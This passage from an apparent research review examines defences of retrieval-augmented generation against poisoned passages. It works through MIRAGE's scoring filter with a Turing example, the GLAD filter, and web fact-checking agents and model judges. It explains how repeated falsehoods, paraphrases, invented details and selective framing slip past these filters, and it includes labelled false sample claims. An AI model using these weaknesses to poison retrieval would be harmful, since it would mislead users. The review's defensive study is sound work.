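7. A final gate applies two tests. Contradictions must make up no more than 98% of the remaining links, and the remaining claims must come from at least two web domains. If both tests pass, the language model answers from the remaining claims alone. Otherwise it ignores retrieval and answers from parametric knowledge.

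The formula is designed to give agreement more weight than reputation. A claim's first supporter adds 0.69 to its score (using the natural logarithm), while changing the source from a forum, the least trusted kind, to Wikipedia, the most trusted, adds only 0.35.

The NLI labels seem fairly accurate, matching human judgements on 91% of 150 pairs, although the model missed 29% of the pairs that people considered unsupported. People chose only between "supported" and "unsupported", so this check doesn't measure how well the model separates contradictions from neutral pairs.

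### The Alan Turing example

Eletter and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the question "Who was Alan Turing?" and six passages, three of them false. Each passage supplies one claim.

| Claim | Source | Supporters | Trust | Retrieval score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived 1912–1954, worked at Bletchley Park | Wikipedia | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| Lived 1912–1954, helped break wartime codes | Britannica | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
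| Introduced the Turing machine in 1936 | Stanford's philosophy encyclopedia | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Born in 1913, led the Manhattan Project | Invented history blog | 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Joined the US National Security Agency in 1940, designed the Enigma cipher | Invented war archive | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Lived until 1962, won the Nobel Prize in Physics | Invented biography site | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

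Britannica's score, for example, is 0.69 + 0.25 + 0.28 = 1.22. The three claims kept in the example have the highest scores and are the true ones. They have one supporting link, no contradictions and three domains, so they pass the gate.

The example makes the task a little easier by giving all three false sites the lowest trust value. The defence's usual rules give any address ending in ".org" a trust of 0.65, which would raise the biography site's score from 0.32 to 0.54, not far below Stanford's 0.64.

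Suppose the example also includes a true but selective sentence, "In 1952 a court convicted Turing of a crime." It omits that the crime was a sexual relationship with another man, and that Turing received a royal pardon in 2013. If the sentence has a source trust of 0.40 and a retrieval score of 0.80, and a lower-scoring passage repeats it, it scores 0.69 + 0.20 + 0.24 = 1.13 and ranks third. The example's rule would keep it and drop the blog's false claim, which scores 0.34, but would also drop the true sentence about the Turing machine.

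Keeping the top three is a simplification, and the full pruning rule is more lenient. Every claim has a positive score, so removing an uncontradicted claim always lowers the total, and the rule keeps it however low its score is. The rule removes the blog's claim because it contradicts two true ones. If each contradiction has a weight of 0.9, removing the claim takes 0.34 off the total but also eliminates 1.8 in penalties.

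This leniency may explain why the filter removes so little. In a sample of questions with fully corrupted retrieval, it kept about 41 of 51 sentences on average.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a filter with the same property. It links whole documents that contradict each other, then looks for the largest group in which no two documents are linked. A document that contradicts none of the others always belongs to that group.

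### How each kind of corruption fares

The next table shows five corruptions, each added separately to the three true claims about Turing. Each false or selective sentence has a trust of 0.40 and a retrieval score of 0.80, and each link has a weight of 0.9. The sentences and weights are invented, but the scores and outcomes follow from the published formulas.

| Corruption | Added sentence | Links | Score | Does pruning keep it? |
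|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact error | Gives 1956 as the year Turing died | Contradicts two claims | 0.44 | No |
| Contradiction | "Turing never worked at Bletchley Park" | Contradicts one claim | 0.44 | No |
| Misleading framing | "In 1952 a court convicted Turing of a crime" | One supporter | 1.13 | Yes |
| Fabrication | "In 1944 the Aldwick Committee commended his methods" | None | 0.44 | Yes |
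| Repeated falsehood | Three passages give 1956 as the year Turing died | Each has two supporters and contradicts two claims | 1.54 each | Yes |

The filter works best on single-fact errors, because a sentence with one wrong year shares most of its words with the correct version. If one passage gives the right year and one gives the wrong year, no other passage supports either one. The filter then usually removes the passage with the lower score, so the choice depends on source trust and retrieval score.

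The defence catches a contradiction only if the two sentences have similar enough wording. Five of the six distinct words in "Turing never worked at Bletchley Park" appear in the Wikipedia sentence, so the overlap is 0.83 and the NLI model checks the pair. "His wartime duties never involved secret codes" also contradicts that sentence but shares none of its words, so the pair never reaches the NLI model. In a diagnostic sample, this word filter cut the average number of pairs per fully corrupted question from 1,215 to 31, which saves a lot of computing but may discard real contradictions. The defence also never compares two sentences from the same passage, so it could miss the self-contradictory documents that Gokul and colleagues built.

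The invented Aldwick Committee passes the filter because no other passage mentions it, and the counter-evidence search would probably find nothing to refute it. A stricter rule that required support from another passage would remove the committee, but also Stanford's true sentence about the Turing machine, which no other passage supports. Agreement alone can't distinguish an invented detail from a true one that only one source reports.

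The selective sentence about the conviction passes the filter because a passage reporting the pardon would add the missing context without contradicting the conviction. The filter cannot record that one sentence changes what a reader should conclude from another. Omission detectors try to identify such cases.

When a falsehood is repeated, the filter can even remove the true claims. Each of the three sentences giving 1956 has two supporters and scores 1.54, more than Wikipedia's 1.40. Britannica's sentence adds 2.12 to the total through its score and its link to Wikipedia, but its three contradictions subtract 2.7, so the filter removes it. The filter then removes Wikipedia's sentence for the same reason. The remaining claims have no contradictions and come from at least two domains, so the gate passes them and the model receives only the false date.

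Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can miss omissions and paraphrased misinformation, and that coordinated falsehoods repeated across sources may look trustworthy. They expect it to treat omissions and paraphrases cautiously, tending to block retrieval when there are few links between claims. The two published tests don't work that way, because a set with no links has a contradiction ratio of zero, the best possible result, so only the count of domains could block it.

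Comparing finished answers can fail for a similar reason. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter and colleagues generated one answer from memory, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and an image, then chose the answer most similar to the other two. With corrupted text, this method scored 0.481, while always using the text-and-image answer scored 0.490. Two of the three answers drew on the same false passages, so they could resemble each other and be chosen over the one from memory. Using several models doesn't necessarily help either. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that agreement across models reached 0.96 while attacks with false passages succeeded nearly 99% of the time.

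### Scores with the defence

On MIRAGE's own test, the defence worked much better than the other defences. The table gives average VeriScores for GPT-4o-mini across the four datasets, as percentages. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and combines the answers. TrustRAG groups similar passages and asks the model to assess them, and AstuteRAG combines the passages with information the model learned in training.

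| Method | Half corrupted | All corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Retrieval without a defence | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| TrustRAG | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| AstuteRAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE's defence | 83.4 | 78.0 |

AstuteRAG had the highest average of the ten rival methods, but GPT-4o-mini did better without retrieval. The no-retrieval baseline is therefore harder for the defence to beat than any of the rival methods.

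By that standard, the result for fully corrupted retrieval is modest. The gate blocked every question, so the model answered them all from memory, and the two-point gain over the baseline can't come from better use of the passages. Eletter and colleagues point out that blocked questions get a different prompt, which tells the model to state its uncertainty and avoid speculation. The other four models also gained about two to three points.

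The mixed result is more impressive, at 7.5 points above the baseline. The gate let through 48.6% of these questions. If the blocked questions averaged 78.0, as they did under full corruption, those let through must have averaged about 89, slightly above the defence's 87.6 with clean passages. The filter probably removed harmful sentences and kept useful ones, although the questions that passed may also have been easier.

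Since many of MIRAGE's "misleading" passages probably contain altered facts, neither result shows that the defence can catch misleading framing.

### Why did the gate block every corrupted set?

The gate let through 87.2% of the questions with clean passages and none of the questions with fully corrupted passages. This result is surprising because the contradiction test is very lenient. A question with 50 or fewer links passes if even one link is supporting. In two samples of questions with fully corrupted passages, the NLI model checked an average of 31 and 55 pairs per question. Neutral pairs produce no link, so most questions probably had fewer than 50 links and would have failed only if contradicting links remained without any supporting ones.

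Eletter and colleagues removed parts of the defence to see how much each one mattered. The scores are again averages for GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Half corrupted | All corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| No counter-evidence search | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| No contradiction test | 70.1 | 74.2 |
| No source-diversity test | 71.3 | 57.3 |
| Neither gate test | 69.6 | 47.7 |

Under full corruption, removing the source-diversity test lowered the score by 20.7 points, while removing the contradiction test lowered it by 3.8. Yet the diversity test only counts the web domains of the remaining claims, and rewriting a passage shouldn't change its domain. About 41 sentences are left per question, and they are very unlikely to all come from one website.

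A likely explanation is that the corrupted passages lost their web addresses. The rewriting prompt banned addresses from the text, and the model's output had no separate place for one. The defence labels a passage's domain "unknown" if it can't find an address. If the researchers saved the new text without the original address, all 20 passages would share the domain "unknown", and the gate would block them whatever they contained. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't state whether the researchers kept the addresses.

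The way the researchers set the limits fits this explanation. They chose both by searching for good values on a held-out fifth of the questions. If missing addresses already separated clean sets from corrupted ones, a contradiction limit stricter than 0.98 would have improved the results little. In the best results they report for each of three NLI models, the gate let through at least 99.5% of clean sets and blocked at least 99.6% of corrupted ones, which suggests that the separation depended little on the NLI model.

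Other results fit this explanation less well. Mixed retrieval includes ten clean passages, which should normally supply at least two domains, but the gate still blocked 51.4% of those questions. Contradictions may have blocked many of them. Under full corruption, missing addresses alone would have blocked every question, so removing the contradiction test should have changed nothing, yet it was followed by a 3.8-point loss. That loss could be due to differences between runs, since it was almost the same when the counter-evidence search was removed.

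The mixed column is also hard to explain. Failing either test blocks a question, so removing one test lets through only questions that pass the other. The two removals therefore affect different questions, and removing both tests should reduce the score by at least the sum of the separate losses, about 25 points, but the loss was only 14. Something else may have differed between the complete defence and the reduced versions, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

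If the addresses were missing, the perfect blocking is weak evidence of how the defence would handle false pages on the real web, which do have addresses. The mixed scores would also be affected, but less. An unknown source gets a trust of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary ".com" site and 0.90 for Wikipedia, so the corrupted sentences would have started with slightly lower scores.

*Trust Before Fusion* gives some evidence that a model can recognise such passages without counting domains. In one of its defences, GPT-4o-mini reads five passages together and judges whether they are trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious. It rejected every corrupted set, but it also rejected clean text too often. On clean text it scored 0.836, compared with 0.920 for always using the text and 0.768 for answering from memory, so it lost more than half the benefit of good passages. The study's rewriting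 prompt also banned web addresses, and any missing addresses may have helped the model identify rewritten passages. Restoring the original address to every rewritten passage and rerunning both defences would show how much they rely on the text.

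## Detectors and fact-checkers that screen passages one at a time

A detector can judge each passage, or each claim in it, separately, often against outside records, whereas filters that look for agreement need several passages to compare. The detector may show that a claim is false, fail to confirm it, or pass it as true. With the relvadine passages, a trial register would show that the year 2014 is false. A search for the Halvorsen Committee would find nothing, so that claim would remain unconfirmed. Every sentence in the shortened passage is true and would pass, although the passage as a whole is misleading.

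### Fifteen patterns of planted evidence

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested a filter that scores each sentence separately. They used a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to write five sentences of false evidence for each of 11,677 fact-checked claims. Each sentence was meant to push a fact-checking system towards a wrong verdict, so the patterns in the sentences depend on the claim's true label.

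| False claims, pushed towards "true" | True claims, pushed towards "false" | Mixed claims, pushed to either extreme |
|---|---|---|
| False confirmation: misleading data back the claim | False refutation: misleading data contradict it | False certainty: one aspect supposedly decides the matter |
| Authority misattribution: an expert or institution seems to endorse it | Authority contradiction: an expert or institution seems to deny it | Authority bias: expert opinion supposedly settles it |
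| Contextual distortion: real facts appear as support | Alternative explanation: another cause replaces the real one | Selective emphasis: only one side's evidence appears |
| Partial truth expansion: one true detail stands for the whole claim | Scope denial: the claim supposedly holds only in narrow cases | Timeline manipulation: the chosen period makes the claim look extreme |
| Consensus manufacturing: many analyses supposedly agree | Evidence absence: official records supposedly contain no support | False dichotomy: the claim must be wholly true or wholly false |

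Many of these sentences are probably false outright, like MIRAGE's "misleading" passages, although several of the patterns, such as contextual distortion and selective emphasis, sound like misleading framing. Gemma was prompted to make definitive claims against the true label, and the template for contextual distortion ends with a statement that the false claim is accurate.

Evidence absence is unusual because it presents a failure to confirm a claim as proof against it. In one example, the true claim is that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers during the pandemic, and the planted sentence is that internal audits contain no record of such a campaign. An outsider can't inspect those audits, so a checker would have to find evidence of the campaign itself.

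The filter, called GLAD, works in four steps:

1. A retriever finds the 20 sentences closest to the claim.
2. GLAD compares the meaning of each sentence with that of the other 19, using the numerical representations that the retriever has already computed. A sentence with a low average similarity is suspicious.
3. It also sorts the sentences into three clusters by vocabulary and assumes that the largest cluster is genuine. The word score is 0.6 times the sentence's distance from the centre of that cluster, plus 0.4 times the share of the 20 sentences that lie outside the sentence's own cluster.
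4. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, averages them and drops the ten most suspicious sentences.

Suppose one sentence belongs to a cluster of 12 and lies 0.2 from its centre. Its word score is 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28. Another belongs to a cluster of three and lies 0.7 from the centre of the largest cluster, so it scores 0.42 + 0.34 = 0.76. GLAD compares sentences only for resemblance. It doesn't look anything up or test whether sentences contradict each other, so it can't show that a claim is false. It may treat a true sentence as suspicious because the wording is unusual, or miss a falsehood written in familiar words.

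Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD with two retrievers on two sets of claims, RAWFC (three possible verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (six). The table gives the fact-checking system's F1 score, averaged over five runs. TrustRAG is the clustering defence that MIRAGE also tested.

| Claims and retriever | Clean evidence | Planted evidence | With TrustRAG | With GLAD | Planted sentences GLAD removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
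| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 86% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.239 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW, the planted sentences made up 7.4% of the evidence and halved the score. GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, the loss was about 0.04, similar to the variation between runs, so the recovery there is weak evidence that GLAD works.

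GLAD always drops ten of 20 sentences, so dropping ten at random would remove half of the planted ones on average. Compared with that, removing 70% is a modest result. If seven of the 20 sentences were planted, GLAD would remove about five of them along with five genuine ones, and about two of the ten it kept would be false. The word score alone removed only 17% to 27% of the planted sentences, well below chance, but it improved the results when combined with the comparison of meanings.

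These scores cover all fifteen patterns together, so they don't show whether invented endorsements are easier to filter than selective emphasis. Gemma also wrote every planted sentence, with instructions to use 15 to 25 words and no hedging, while the genuine evidence came from untidy web reports. GLAD may partly be detecting this difference in style. Qazi and colleagues list the use of a single generator as a limitation, and note that an attacker who knew about GLAD could copy the vocabulary of the surrounding sentences.

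The test also differs from most others in this field because the researchers planted sentences only in the training evidence and then tested the system on clean evidence. The results show how much false evidence can damage a fact-checker's training, but not how often a fact-checker relies on a false passage it is given.

### Invented articles and rewritten ones

A system with web search can compare a claim with outside records, and search also protected Gemini models in a small part of MedMisBench. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used web search to check misleading articles that models had either invented from a topic alone or made by rewriting real news articles. They instructed a fact-checking agent, a program based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to split each article into 10 to 20 claims, search for each one, and copy out the evidence it found.

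In one matched pair of conditions, the agent found support for 9.5% of the claims in invented articles and 82.7% of those in rewritten ones, compared with about 96% for the original news articles. The rewritten articles had more support than the invented ones in all seven such pairs. This pair had the widest gap, and the narrowest was about 12 points.

An article can have a high average score and still mislead readers. Suppose a rewrite has 15 claims and changes only the one that matters most, such as whether a vaccine caused a death. If the other 14 are true, the article scores 93%, only slightly below the average for real news. A reader who sees only the score would probably trust the article.

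Flagging every article with an unconfirmed claim would catch the rewrite, but also many real articles. If the agent has an independent 96.3% chance of supporting each claim in a real article, it will fail to support at least one claim in about 43% of real articles with 15 claims. The true share is probably lower because unsupported claims tend to cluster, but there would still be many false alarms. Flagging only claims that the agent has shown to be false would avoid most of them.

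A low score for an invented article shows that the agent could not support most of its claims, but not that the agent refuted them. The agent's instructions forbid a verdict of "refuted" without explicit refuting evidence, and a separate program changes any "refuted" verdict that lacks such evidence to "insufficient". The main results give only the share of supported claims, so the other 90.5% in the matched pair combines false, conflicting and unconfirmed claims.

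How easily the agent can refute an invention depends on what the article invents. In one example, an article about the US Federal Reserve's March 2024 interest-rate decision gives February's job growth as 151,000, when the official figure was 275,000, and reports a vote of 9 to 1, when the minutes record a unanimous one. The agent refuted both claims because they concern a real event with a public record. If an article described an unpublished memo from an unnamed official, the agent would have nothing to check the claims against. Huang and colleagues found that models could cite real agencies for claims the agent couldn't settle without expert help or private data.

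Real names also make an invention look better sourced than it is. Depending on the model, 52% to 90% of the institutions in the invented articles existed, compared with 5% to 36% of the people. Confirming that an institution exists therefore doesn't verify the expert who supposedly works there.

An article is called "invented" here because a model was asked to invent it, even if its claims turned out to be true. In one condition outside the matched pair, the agent found support for 98% of the claims in GPT-5.4's invented articles, so those articles were mostly accurate.

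Checking an article cost an estimated 17.9 US cents on average, about 12 times the 1.5 cents it cost to generate one. Web searches made up 11.5 cents of the checking cost. At the assumed price of 2.5 cents per search, the agent averaged fewer than five searches per article, so some of an article's 10 to 20 claims must have shared a search or gone without one. At the same rate, checking 20 passages of this length would add about $3.57 to the cost of answering a question. The added cost would be lower for shorter passages and higher for a more thorough check.

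### Refuting a claim and failing to confirm it

The agent's rule about refuting evidence is common in careful fact-checking. For example, *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles that models write from memory, prompts its checker to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", if the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* warns that without this rule, a checker would treat missing evidence as contradiction and overcount false claims.

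The rule keeps true statements about obscure subjects from being marked false, but it does the same for invented ones. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the project, reports verdicts on 20,092 claims. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of confirmed claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown false stayed below 2%. The paper concludes that the model wasn't producing more falsehoods and that outside sources didn't cover its true statements, but the figures don't establish this. If the model invented more details about obscure subjects, few sources would contradict them, and the false share could stay as low.

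The absence of a claim from a record is stronger evidence when the record is complete. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of a New York Court of Appeals decision and a claim about it. The models had to label the claim supported, refuted or not found. The table shows how often they chose the right label. The last column leaves out Llama 3.3 because it did much worse than the others on missing material.

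| How the claim departs from the decision | Intended label | All seven models | Without Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a condition in the ruling | Refuted | 97% | 97% |
| Reverses the outcome | Refuted | 96% | 96% |
| Swaps one name for another in the decision | Refuted | 91% | 93% |
| Confuses the majority with a dissent | Refuted | 86% | 86% |
| Adds a plausible procedural detail | Not found | 81% | 89% |
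| Describes an argument nobody discussed | Not found | 80% | 84% |
| Cites a case the decision never mentions | Not found | 72% | 83% |

The models accepted 15.4% of the "not found" claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the refuted ones. Without Llama, the first figure falls to 9.9% and the second is unchanged. Models are therefore more likely to accept an addition than a contradiction, but Llama, a weak model, accounts for much of the gap. The table also shows that confusing a majority with a dissent is about as hard to catch as some additions.

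Some of the "not found" labels are debatable. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision gives only the number of the traffic law that defines this offence. Models that called the claim supported had correctly supplied the meaning from their own knowledge. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words don't appear in the text, but a lawyer might well accept the description.

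A fabricated citation may deserve a stronger label than "not found". If a claim says that a court discussed a case in its decision, and the full text never mentions that case, the claim is false, because the full text contains everything the court wrote in that decision.

*FabScore* checks AI-written research papers against the code behind them. A coding agent examines and runs the code, then judges whether each reported result is reproducible, fabricated or unverifiable. It labelled 21.2% of the claims in 144 papers as fabricated, and human checks found that 98.6% of its fabrication labels were correct. An invented number can therefore be easy to expose if someone can rerun the experiment that supposedly produced it.

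Most checks don't have such a record, so the verdict depends heavily on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. A specialised checking model labelled 28.8% of the claims unsupported and a language model labelled 11.0% unsupported, but only 8.7% were labelled unsupported by both. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that the distinction between refuted claims and claims with too little evidence was unclear in every dataset it covered.

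Answering "not enough evidence" whenever two models disagree doesn't solve the problem. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tried this with a language model and a natural language inference (NLI) model. The table compares the wrong verdicts this corrected with the right verdicts it replaced.

| Language model | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts replaced |
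|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral | 77 | 178 |

Mistral benefited most from the cautious rule because it accepted the most claims without it. It labelled 179 claims with too little evidence as supported, compared with 65 for Llama and 35 for Qwen. Even so, the rule left Mistral with 101 fewer correct verdicts overall. The rule reduces the risk of accepting an invention as true, but it also hides many claims the language model had correctly confirmed or refuted.

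### Do model judges notice faults in reports?

Developers also use language models to grade the work of research agents, programs that search for sources and write long reports. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested these judges on reports and on records of how agents had worked, not on retrieved passages, so its results are only indirect evidence about filters for RAG.

The researchers took 200 short extracts from finished reports and had a language model introduce one fault into each. Two people checked that every altered version contained the intended fault. A judge then scored the original and altered reports separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows success rates as percentages for six of the 14 judges.

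| Judge | Relevance | Faithfulness to evidence | Expression | Coherence | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.7 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 65.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5 | 44.6 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 37.3 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 32.5 |

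The faithfulness column combines 29 fabrications, 26 faulty citations and 28 cases of missing evidence, so it doesn't give a detection rate for fabrication alone. REFLECT also defines fabrication more broadly than most of the tests described so far. Its printed example changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound, in a sentence about fertiliser. A chemist could refute this single-fact error. A faulty citation can be even subtler, such as two swapped reference numbers.

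A clearer fabrication appears in one altered record of an agent's reasoning, where the agent cites a nonexistent Congressional Budget Office finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal tax rate. The best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 38.0% of the reasoning faults that involved fabricated or omitted evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex, which did best on reports, succeeded on 19.7%.

A judge can succeed without identifying the fault, let alone showing that a claim is false, because scores can vary by chance. A judge that scored each pair at random, with few ties, would succeed nearly half the time. Ties count as failures, so a judge that detected a small error but used a coarse scale could give both versions the same score and fail. The share of pairs in which the altered version scored higher would help to distinguish random scoring from ties.

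Models succeeded more often when they judged a smaller piece of text. With detailed scoring criteria, GPT-5.4's success rate on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it scored only the relevant extract, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. One false sentence has less effect on the score of a long report, just as one false claim barely lowers an article's average in VEX-Bench. But the researchers already knew which extract contained the fault. Someone checking a new report would have to score every extract and know how often the judge gives low scores to sound extracts.
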